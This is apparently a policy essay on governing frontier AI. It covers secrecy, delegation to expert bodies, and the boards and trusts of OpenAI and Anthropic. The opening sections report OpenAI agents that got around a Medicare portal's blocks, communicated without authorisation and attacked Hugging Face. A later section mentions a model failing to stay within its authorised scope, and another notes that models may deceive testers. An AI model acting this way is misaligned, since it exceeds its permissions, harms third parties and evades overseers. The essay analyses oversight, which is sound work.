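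The government lost time as well. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. The news took about another week to reach the prime minister's office. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government announced the breach on 24 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

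The direct harm seems to have been small. The defence minister said the portal held aggregated figures and no patients' medical histories, and OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. But for most of those 83 days only OpenAI could have said whether the agent had done so, and for almost two months even OpenAI did not know there was anything to check.

### What outsiders could have caught

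Services Australia could have caught the Medicare intrusion in June. Albanese said that the system had blocked the agent and that the agent had found a way around the blocks, which is the kind of activity a security team looks for. The agency could also have repaired the portal nearly a month earlier if OpenAI had told it in August. On 15 September its staff confirmed that the weakness was still there, so anyone else who found it before then could have used it.

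The agency could not easily have worked out what the intruder was, or that it belonged to a company whose other agents were misbehaving at about the same time. The breach took place after the May sightings at OpenAI and eight days before the alert of 27 June. Only OpenAI had the records needed to connect these events. Hugging Face likewise detected the attack on its own computers but could not see the message board the agents had used beforehand.

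An outside reviewer with access to OpenAI's logs in May might have recognised the danger, though the company's own engineers had the evidence and did not understand it. A reviewer whose only job was to look for such dangers would have had more time and less reason to keep the tests running, but could still have been wrong.

After the attack, OpenAI asked METR and another outside research group, Redwood Research, to investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their remit covered only 7 to 13 July. The Indian Express adds that OpenAI set the terms and let the three investigators into its offices for only a few days. They produced a 91-page account of how the agents organised the attack. Their remit excluded the decisions in May and June that had allowed the tests to continue, so the public knows about those decisions mainly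 from OpenAI's own report.

Better access to one company would not be enough. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the UN brief on the attack from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Somebody would have to collect reports from many companies and their victims. In the United States, Representative Suhas Subramanyam complained after the attack that such reporting was still voluntary.

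### Which secrets are worth keeping

Some secrets protect the public and are worth keeping, even though fewer people can then catch mistakes. Model weights are the clearest example, but detailed instructions for getting past a model's safeguards would also help anyone who wanted to misuse it. If OpenAI had published the weakness in the Medicare portal in August, it would have shown hackers where to look. Apollo Research wants more scrutiny of internal deployment, but it still limits the sensitive information of the companies it audits to as few people as is practical, and warns that some of this information could cause serious harm in the wrong hands.

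Kokotajlo once held a broader version of this view. He thought openness would intensify the race, and that someone who cut corners on safety or used AI to seize power would win it. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless, and that the Chinese government will find out what American companies are doing even if the American public doesn't. He notes that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

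The comparison is less convincing for competition between American companies, which cannot spy on one another as a state can. A rival might learn from a published result which line of research works, or use the result to raise money to pursue it. Kokotajlo thinks people tend to exaggerate the downsides of openness, but he does not estimate how much it would speed up competitors, and much of the disagreement depends on that number.

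He proposes a compromise that keeps the weights secret and opens up almost everything else. Once a company's systems reached a set level on agreed tests, it would publish its best internal scores and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it still used internally. It would also publish its safety case for comment and let employees criticise it without prior approval. He thinks this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower on the safety problems, though the same small group would still make the decisions. Ten thousand people could also leak a good deal. Monitoring might catch a researcher who asked for help with a weapon, but would be less likely to catch one who told a competitor what the model could do.

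A company can take the more modest step of treating secrecy about capabilities separately from secrecy about decisions. The first hides what a model can do and how the company built it, while the second hides who approved an action, what warnings they had received and why they went ahead. A thief could use a training method or a list of unrepaired software flaws, but could do very little with the news that a safety team had asked for four more weeks and the board had allowed one.

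Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving a supervisor the full record of each important decision and giving the public a summary. A record's content could be classified, but its existence could not, and the company could withhold material from the summary only for a stated reason and period. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have kept the technical details of the June alert private while disclosing that staff had reviewed unauthorised communication between agents and let the test continue, and someone outside the company might then have asked why.

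The two kinds of secrecy can be hard to separate. A company that says it halted a release because the model can break into a widely used operating system reveals a capability along with its reason. It could tell a supervisor the reason immediately and the public after engineers fix the flaw.

Publishing a board's decisions also doesn't correct a faulty briefing. Outsiders who learn that the board overruled a warning can demand an explanation. But they can't discover that the warning itself missed the real fault without access to the model or its logs, which most of the public cannot safely have. A few outsiders could, and one proposal is to embed evaluators in the company. These evaluators could also check whether the material a company withholds is dangerous or merely embarrassing, since the company has an interest in passing off one as the other.

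## The case for leaving decisions to a small expert body

Most people cannot safely be given access to a frontier model's weights or logs, and few could interpret them, so someone has to judge the evidence on everyone else's behalf. Even a person who takes the dangers of secrecy and concentrated power seriously could conclude that a small group of experts should do this.

### What a small group does well

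It takes years of training to tell whether a strange test result reveals a hidden aim in the AI or a flaw in the test. Legislators who voted on such a question would have to follow whichever expert they trusted, so experts would still decide it, but without taking public responsibility for the decision.

A small group can also act quickly. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board within days in 2026, and legislatures rarely pass a law that fast. Five people with the authority to stop a test could do so by telephone the same night.

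Small groups are also less likely to leak secrets. Suppose each person who knows a dangerous secret has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. With n people, the chance that it gets out within the year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5% for five people and more than 99% for five hundred.

Experts with fixed terms and no shares in the company would also have less reason to favour short-term gains. A chief executive preparing a share sale, or a president facing an election, benefits from a fast release now, while other people may suffer the consequences later.

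Democracies do not have an impressive record with comparable technology either. In a 1953 essay, the political scientist Robert Dahl called it scarcely debatable that democratic processes did not work effectively for atomic energy (cited on the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk, 2016). Shaveko goes much further in *The democracy and substantive justice*, questioning universal suffrage because governing takes virtues and skills that, he argues, some people inevitably have more of than others.

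### Dahl's argument against guardianship

Dahl nevertheless became a leading critic of guardianship, which is rule by a few who supposedly know best and do not answer to the people they rule. He set out his objections in the book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985) and condensed them in *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture he gave in Chile. He finds guardianship in Plato, Confucius and Lenin, and tests it on nuclear weapons because he thinks no other subject supports it better. Guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and virtue, by which he means the will to pursue the public good instead of their own.

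Dahl sees no reason to think that the officials who plan for nuclear war have better moral judgement than anyone else, and their specialisation may even weaken it. They must decide whether a country may threaten a war that it would be wrong to fight, which targets it may strike, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. They cannot answer these questions from physics or military training. A frontier AI council faces similar questions, such as how much risk of disaster to accept in exchange for faster medical research.

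Dahl also doubts that experts know enough. Specialists master one subject and have to neglect others, and no single science combines moral and technical understanding. He suggests that anyone who claims to have such a science should set out their policies in a dozen fields and let specialists in each examine them. Experts also rely on non-technical assumptions about how the world works. When the United States put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, critics used common sense to predict that the Soviet Union would copy the idea. It did, arms control became harder, and the Pentagon later suggested that both sides return to single warheads.

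Expertise helps even less in deciding how much risk to take. Dahl borrows an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would certainly save 200 of them. Another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so on average it also saves 200. Most people prefer the certain programme. When the same options are described differently, most prefer the gamble, and sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones.

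As for virtue, Dahl cites Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt. He finds it confirmed by the authoritarian governments of the twentieth century, many of which claimed to be guardians. Subordinates gave their rulers distorted information, and nobody found a satisfactory way to select and train rulers or remove bad ones.

The moral objection is the hardest to answer, because more training in computer science would not resolve it. The objection about knowledge is weaker, because experts' mistakes do not show that a parliament would have done better. On a narrow question, such as whether a test is faulty, specialists are very likely to judge better than the public. Dahl's historical evidence concerns whole governments, so it applies to an AI committee mainly if controlling AI would give the committee power over much else.

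Defenders of small councils can also ask for delegated authority, which is less than guardianship. Dahl distinguishes authority that the people delegate and can take back from authority that they give to guardians permanently and could recover only by revolution. Democracies often delegate to experts, sometimes on matters that are technical, urgent or secret.

### Independent central banks

Central banks set interest rates and influence how much money circulates. The main argument for keeping politicians away from these decisions is the problem of time inconsistency, which the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described in 1977. A policy is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to promise but is no longer the best one to carry out once people have relied on the promise.

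For example, a government promises low inflation, and workers and employers agree wages on that basis. The government can then create extra jobs for a while by letting prices rise faster than they expected. In a simple version of the theory, the government tries to minimise

cost = π²/2 − b(π − πᵉ),

where π is inflation in per cent, πᵉ is the inflation that people expect, and b is the value the government puts on the jobs that a surprise creates. Whatever people expect, the government's best choice is π = b. People can work this out, so they expect b, and there is no surprise and no extra employment. If b is 4, the country ends up with 4% inflation at a cost of 8. A government that could bind itself to zero inflation would have a cost of zero. Nobody in this story is foolish or dishonest. The government can improve matters by handing the decision to a bank that values surprises less.

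A government can give an expert body some decisions and keep others. *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, a 2007 Congressional Research Service review for the US Congress, describes a distinction that the economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer drew between goals and instruments. A government can choose the goal, such as stable prices, and leave the central bank free to set interest rates to achieve it.

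The best-known evidence comes from Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*. They compared 16 developed countries between 1955 and 1988, scoring each central bank's independence from 1 to 4, with the US Federal Reserve at 3.5. Countries with more independent banks had lower and steadier inflation. Alesina and Summers found little evidence that independence affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates, so it seemed to have almost no economic downside. Average inflation in the 1970s was 4.9% in Germany and 5.0% in Switzerland, which both had very independent banks, compared with 12.5% in Italy and 12.6% in Britain, according to International Monetary Fund figures in the congressional review.

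Later work weakened the finding. The Congressional Research Service points out that Alesina and Summers relied on scatter diagrams and did not control for other influences. When Jeffrey Fuhrer controlled for them in 1997, the link between independence and inflation was no longer statistically significant. But in the same year Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron also used controls and found a large effect in 18 high-income countries. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because a country whose voters hate inflation may both set up an independent bank and keep inflation low for other reasons.

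The review also suggests that most of the benefit of independence came from rules that stopped a government from making the bank finance its deficits. Shielding the board from politicians made a negligible difference. A frontier AI council might likewise gain more from a firm legal limit on what a president or chief executive can demand of it than from long terms of office for its members.

### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

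The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978 to approve surveillance of suspected spies and other foreign intelligence targets, does most of its work in secret. The Chief Justice appoints its eleven members, all federal judges, for up to seven years, and one of them is on duty each week to handle routine requests. In almost all cases the judges hear only the government's side.

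Between 1979 and 2012, agencies made 33,900 requests to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which refused 11, an approval rate of 99.97%. Clarke argues in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* that this rate is little proof that the court is a rubber stamp, as critics call it. Government lawyers know what the judges will accept and have no reason to file applications that will fail. Court staff also tell them a judge's preliminary view before they submit the final version, so they can fix or drop a weak application. Judges handling ordinary criminal wiretap requests, a much more politically varied group, approved 99.93% of them between 1968 and 2012.

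The court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, later told Congress that 24.4% of submissions over three months in 2013 had changed substantively before the final filing, after the court raised questions (Wakeman 2013, *More FISC Details*). But according to KBIA (2013), a Missouri radio station, Walton also said the court's legal staff might meet government lawyers two or three times a week, which could suggest an overly close relationship.

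The choice of what to count makes a great difference. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), the government filed 250 final applications in 2025 that included electronic surveillance. The court approved surveillance in all of them and modified only eight of the proposed orders. A separate count of that year's applications for surveillance and physical searches includes changes to drafts and withdrawals after a warning from the court:

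| Outcome in 2025, counting proposed applications | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Granted as proposed | 157 | 61% |
| Modified | 82 | 32% |
| Denied in part | 15 | 6% |
| Denied in full | 3 | 1% |

The court changed or refused 39% of the government's initial proposals. It can also refuse important proposals. ODNI, the office that coordinates American intelligence agencies, reports that the court denied approval for a counternarcotics surveillance programme in February 2025 and approved a new version in April.

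Neither count shows whether the judges decided correctly. In 2016 and 2017 the court approved four successive applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in them, according to the ABA Journal's *Probe of Russian influence wasn’t motivated by bias, IG report says*. FBI agents had also misled their own superiors on three key issues, according to the legal website Lawfare. The judges relied on the agency they were supposed to check, and had no opposing lawyer to point out these problems.

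The inspector general then sampled 29 other applications and found errors in every one, according to Axios' *DOJ watchdog finds flaws in FISA process beyond Carter Page application* (2020), though a Lawfare analysis judged that these errors could not plausibly have misled the court. The important point for a council is that an official outside the court could open and check the files. The target of an ordinary wiretap can usually challenge it at trial, Clarke notes, but intelligence surveillance rarely gets that far. The court now also appoints outside advisers in some cases, and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted seven appointments in 2024.

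### The General Advisory Committee and the hydrogen bomb

The General Advisory Committee is a closer parallel to frontier AI, because it had to judge in secret whether to build something potentially catastrophic while a rival was catching up. Congress created it in 1946 to give scientific and technical advice to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. The president appointed its nine members, who included Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired it. The committee could only advise, so it was not a council in the sense used here.

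The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than many Americans had expected. Some physicists and officials wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs dropped on Japan. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee for its view, and eight members met in Washington at the end of October. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but unanimously advised against making one.

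Their reasons were largely moral. They thought the weapon's power had no limit and its use would kill vast numbers of civilians. Six members said the United States should never build it. Fermi and Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. The absent member, Glenn Seaborg, had written beforehand that he deplored the prospect but could not conclude that the country should hold back.

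The commission's own five members then split three to two against a crash programme. President Truman turned to a three-member committee of the secretaries of state and defence and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, who had serious doubts. On 31 January 1950, after meeting the committee for only a few minutes, Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead. The United States tested its first full-scale device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union exploded a smaller bomb with thermonuclear fuel nine months later.

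Whether Truman was right depends on what the Soviet Union would otherwise have done. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design its bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or as weakness. The committee estimated the schedule well, although the successful design depended on a 1951 idea that its members could not have assessed.

The case supports Dahl in one respect. The experts knew enough about the technology to say that the bomb was probably feasible, but that knowledge gave them no special authority on whether to build it, and an elected president could overrule them. Yet the public was hardly better placed to judge than if the committee had decided alone. People learned about the project mainly from leaks, including a senator's remarks on television, and did not see the committee's reasons before Truman announced his decision. Truman also took his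 final advice from a smaller group than the one he overruled.

Oppenheimer's case shows a danger of letting officials punish their advisers. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew his security clearance after a hearing on charges that included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Other scientists could easily conclude that unwelcome advice might end their careers.

### The conditions for safe delegation

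Delegation was most tolerable where the experts had a narrow mandate and a measurable goal, where somebody else appointed them and could remove them, and where their errors were reversible. The precedents met these conditions to different degrees:

| Condition | Central banks | Surveillance court | General Advisory Committee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow mandate | Usually stable prices, sometimes with employment | Whether a request meets a legal standard | Technical in law, but moral in practice |
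| Measurable goal | Inflation, which others can check | Partly, since auditors can compare requests with files | None |
| Appointment and removal by others | Usually the government, within legal limits | The Chief Justice appoints, for a limited term | The president appointed |
| Reversible errors | Mostly, though a recession does lasting harm | Orders expire, but lost privacy does not return | Advice to wait was reversible, but building the bomb was not |

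Frontier AI councils mostly lack a narrow mandate, but legislatures could supply one. A law could set how much risk is acceptable and whom a model must never serve, and leave a council to decide which tests a model has to pass. This would separate the goal from the instruments, as is done with central banks, and would answer part of Dahl's moral objection by leaving the moral questions to elected officials. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, describes a similar rule in American law, under which Congress must give an expert agency a guiding principle along with its power. Courts can then check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, even if the judges could not have done the science. Caputo is writing about delegation to AI systems, but the rules he draws on were made for human experts.

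A mandate over a general-purpose technology would be hard to keep narrow, because a decision about one frontier model can affect medicine, policing, warfare and employment at once. Legislators would also have to quantify acceptable risk. They may prefer to leave it vague, but then the council would have to make the moral choice of how much risk to accept.

A measurable goal is the hardest condition to meet. Statisticians publish inflation figures every month, and shoppers notice if the figures are badly wrong. There is no such figure for alignment, and a model may behave better during tests than in use. A council could publish other figures, such as how many serious incidents a company had or how long it took to tell the victims. These would help outsiders judge how careful a company is, but they could look excellent right up until a catastrophe.

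A long run without disaster would prove little about a council's judgement. Suppose a council accepts a 2% chance of catastrophe each time it approves a model, and the risks are independent. Its chance of getting through 30 approvals without a catastrophe is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. If it did, its members might conclude from their perfect record that their judgement was sound, although nobody should have let them keep taking that risk.

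It would be easier to arrange for others to appoint and remove the council's members. A legislature could require several public bodies to choose the members, bar them from holding shares in AI companies, and set the grounds on which someone else could dismiss them. Company trusts whose members choose their own successors are closer to guardianship in this respect. The grounds for dismissal would have to cover neglect and dishonesty but not unwelcome advice, or members could be punished for their advice, as Oppenheimer was. The appointing bodies would also need their own source of evidence.

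Not all mistakes with frontier AI can be reversed. A council that wrongly delays a training run can approve it next month, although the delay does harm if falling behind a competitor is dangerous. But if it wrongly lets a model work on its successors, it may not be able to undo the result. The power to stop is therefore easier to delegate than the power to proceed, and a council could be allowed to order a stop on weaker evidence than it would need to approve something irreversible.

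Approvals could also expire, as surveillance orders do. A council might allow a new model to work inside the company for 30 days, without internet access or permission to help train other models, and require new evidence before extending the approval. This would replace one large decision with several smaller ones that the council could still reverse. Expiry dates would not help if the model deceived its testers throughout the 30 days, or if the company came to rely on the model for so much of its work that it could not switch it off.

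## Self-appointed boards and trusts at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic already leave their largest decisions to small bodies that no public authority appointed. Each commercial company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI also has a charitable foundation above its board to protect that purpose, and Anthropic has a trust. How well these bodies protect it depends on how independent they are of the people they are supposed to restrain.

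### What independence consists of

A body can be independent in one respect and dependent in another, so it helps to ask five separate questions about it.

- Who appoints its members? Founders who choose their own overseers will probably choose people they already agree with.
- Who can remove them? A member who could lose the post over an unwelcome vote has a reason not to cast one.
- Who pays them? This includes shares as well as salaries, since a member who owns shares may lose money when a release slips.
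- Who informs them? Members who all rely on one briefing will share its mistakes.
- Who can override them, either by reversing a decision or by abolishing the body?

American federal judges are independent in some ways but not in others. A president appoints them, but only Congress can remove them and the Constitution forbids cutting their pay, so they often rule against the president who chose them. Higher courts can override them. Judges on the surveillance court have the same protections but depend on the government for most of their information.

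Trustees can be independent of a company without being independent of everyone. If nobody could remove or overrule them, they would be guardians in Dahl's sense.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, including the business that sold its products. Its directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, and Sam Altman had helped design the structure. On paper the board was about as independent as a company board can be, because it chose its own members and neither investors nor staff could dismiss them or reverse their decisions.

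On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The decision threatened a valuation of more than $80 billion. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, pressed for his return, as did venture capitalists. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom held valuable shares, threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

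Sources disagree about whether safety was a reason for Altman's removal. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's reconstituted board commissioned an independent review, which blamed a breakdown in trust and not concerns about AI safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, said in a 2024 podcast interview that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

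These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A board that cannot trust what its chief executive tells it about safety has lost its main way of overseeing safety, even if no particular model worries it at the time.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. Nobody could overrule the directors, but investors could withhold money and staff could leave, and OpenAI would have been worth little without either. Staff who refuse orders can check a leader who tries to seize power, but here their refusal protected a leader from the board that was supposed to check him. The directors had also given the staff almost no evidence for the charge. To stop something, a board needs people who will carry out its decision, and it is more likely to have them if it can show its evidence to someone they trust.

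### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object as long as OpenAI met certain conditions. Under a memorandum of understanding with California, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The foundation's own directors choose their successors, so only the two attorneys general represent the public in the arrangement.

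The memorandum also explicitly allows the foundation's Safety and Security Committee to require changes to safety procedures, and even to halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

However, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, Stokel-Walker reports. The committee can intervene, but the release does not need its approval. It can therefore stay passive for years without forming a view of every model, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether it was satisfied or inattentive.

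The committee's explicit power to halt covers releases, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face and broke into the Medicare portal were working inside OpenAI. The committee might be able to control internal deployment through its power to change safety procedures, but in an emergency a company could dispute an implied power more easily than an explicit one.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, so if they concluded that the board was acting recklessly, they would have to consider removing themselves. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she worries that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

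The foundation also has a financial interest. If the commercial company were worth $1 trillion, the foundation's stake would be worth $260 billion, and it would lose $26 billion if halting a release cut the valuation by 10%. Even a director who sought no personal gain could regret losing that much money for charity. The attorneys general anticipated this problem and made it a condition that directors disregard shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security matters. A conscientious director can cite this rule to impatient investors, but it is hard to enforce against a less conscientious one, who can nearly always find a safety argument for releasing a model.

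OpenAI has reduced the overlap slightly. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, observes the commercial board's meetings but cannot vote. Neither change gives the committee its own source of information. Aprill points out that it is hard to know how well the company is governed because the law requires it to disclose little.

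The conditions might not last. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, an observer quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. The attorneys general could refuse. They are more secure than the nonprofit directors were in 2023, because investors and staff cannot force them out by threatening to leave.

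### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had called off the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. It is not publicly clear who made that decision, but under the Preparedness Framework it would ordinarily have been Altman or the person he designated.

If Altman ordered the halt, the episode shows that OpenAI's management can restrain itself at some disadvantage to the company, but leaves the safety committee's power untested. If the committee ordered it over Altman's objection, that would be much stronger evidence that the 2025 settlement works. OpenAI could say which happened without revealing anything about how the model works.

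### Who votes on what at Anthropic

During the weekend of Altman's dismissal, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not, Time reports. Anthropic had created a different structure, in which a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust would eventually choose most of its directors. The company has since changed that structure considerably.

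Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. It had filed its prospectus on 26 October, as Anthropic (2026) announced that day. The company has five classes of shares, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes on its cover:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
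| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust elects and removes four of the directors, and holders of Class F and Class A shares elect the other three. Two of those three are Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, who is the company's president and chairs the board. The company had not named the third when The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* described a draft of the prospectus in September.

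If the board decides by simple majority, as boards usually do, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three to stop a training run or dismiss Dario Amodei against the founders' wishes. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss him itself. It would have to rely on the directors it had already chosen or replace them with people willing to act, and replacing them could take too long to stop a dangerous training run.

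The founders win any other general vote on which most of them agree. They hold the single Class F share through Founder LLC, in which each continuing founder has one vote. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore direct the share's 50.1% of the votes. In practice their margin would be wider, because they also own ordinary Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 245 million of these for each founder, including some stock options, or about 1.7 billion altogether.

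A deadlock among the founders gives the other shareholders more influence. According to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), the Class F share then votes in proportion to the other shares. Suppose six founders remain and split three to three on a proposal, while 60% of the other votes are in favour. The Class F votes would also divide 60 to 40, and the proposal would pass.

The founders' share carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders, but the cover of the prospectus makes an exception for the trust's directors, who are the majority of the board. The Legal 500 overstates the share's power by describing it as applying to every stockholder vote. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing for his blog thezvi, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely. That may be a fair description of ordinary business, since they also hold several of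 its top jobs. But if the trust's directors are willing to vote against the founders, the founders keep control only if somebody can override the trust.

### Who can override the trust

Anthropic's investors could once change the company's trust without the trustees' consent, a power Fortune calls a kill switch. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described provisions that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust or its powers this way. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post about the charter the company had before going public, found that changes to the trust needed a special level of support called the "Transfer Approval Threshold".

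The Legal 500 reports that the first confidential draft of the prospectus contained no founder share and that Anthropic added it in a later amendment. Mowshowitz reads the final arrangement as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The prospectus's cover is consistent with his reading, since it mentions employee votes on "certain limited matters", but it does not list those matters. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure takes substantial agreement among several parties, which suggests that the founders cannot change it alone. How easily they could change it with the employees depends on the majority each group needs.

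Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where a company's board must ordinarily propose a charter amendment before holders of a majority of the votes can approve it. The founders' share could supply the votes, but the trust could block the proposal by choosing directors who opposed it, a protection that a separate override would remove.

If Mowshowitz is right, the trust has become less dependent on investors and more dependent on management. The founders' power to overrule the trust is more worrying than a similar power held by outside investors, because the founders run the company and its directors may one day need to stop them. The employees' consent would be a check on the founders. Some employees know a great deal about the models and might side with the trust if they had seen alarming evidence. They might equally side with the chief executive, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. According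 to Mowshowitz, votes in the employee class depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity, so the people who know most about a model may not have the most votes.

Commercial partners could still pressure Anthropic without voting. Microsoft had no seat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman, but it helped reverse the decision. Cloud marketplaces run by partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft bring in about 48% of Anthropic's revenue, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

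### When the founders leave

The founders' share has no expiry date, but it lapses if too few of them remain members of Founder LLC. The Straits Times reports that a founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. If there are fewer than three members for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company redeems the Class F and Class E shares without payment. The process takes about a year and a half from the departure that leaves fewer than three members.

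Control could become concentrated before that happens. If three founders were left, any two could direct 50.1% of the general votes. Successors to the founders also count towards the minimum, so the share could outlast the people Anthropic created it for.

After the share has gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Companies once used such boards to discourage hostile takeovers, because a buyer could not replace all the directors at once. The same arrangement would also slow shareholders who wanted to remove negligent directors. Anthropic has also planned for the trust's shares ending up with someone who is not bound by its mission. In that case, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

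The trust would gain most if the founders left. It would still choose the majority of the board, and the employee shares that might have helped overrule it would no longer exist. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company at that point, though he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

### The trustees and what they know

The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, a stronger safeguard against financial conflicts of interest than most company boards have. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who has worked in global health, and the trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the national security expert Richard Fontaine. The founders helped select the first trustees. Under the terms Anthropic announced in 2023, trustees choose their own successors.

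Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such a role is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He sees the founders' part in choosing them as either a way to preserve the company's mission or a reason to doubt the trustees' independence. Both could be true, because a founder who cared about safety would want trustees who cared about it too, and might choose people who trusted the founder's judgement about it without noticing.

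Frazier also found no explicit requirement in the prospectus that Anthropic's managers defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI's safety committee has clearer power over such decisions. In October 2026, the members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They have relevant experience of regulation and government, but neither is an AI researcher, and they would probably learn about a worrying test result from the people who built the model. So would the trustees, unless outside assessors report to them directly.

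Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, KSL reports. The trust's power exists to restrain management, but the exemption that comes with it has made it easier for her to influence some appointments.

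### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In September 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion, it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a Substack post, quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models became dangerous faster than the safeguards improved. A longtime critic of the company recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

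Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may only lose ground to less careful rivals. But the pledge mattered most in a close race, because a company with a long lead can pause without losing much and hardly needs to bind itself in advance.

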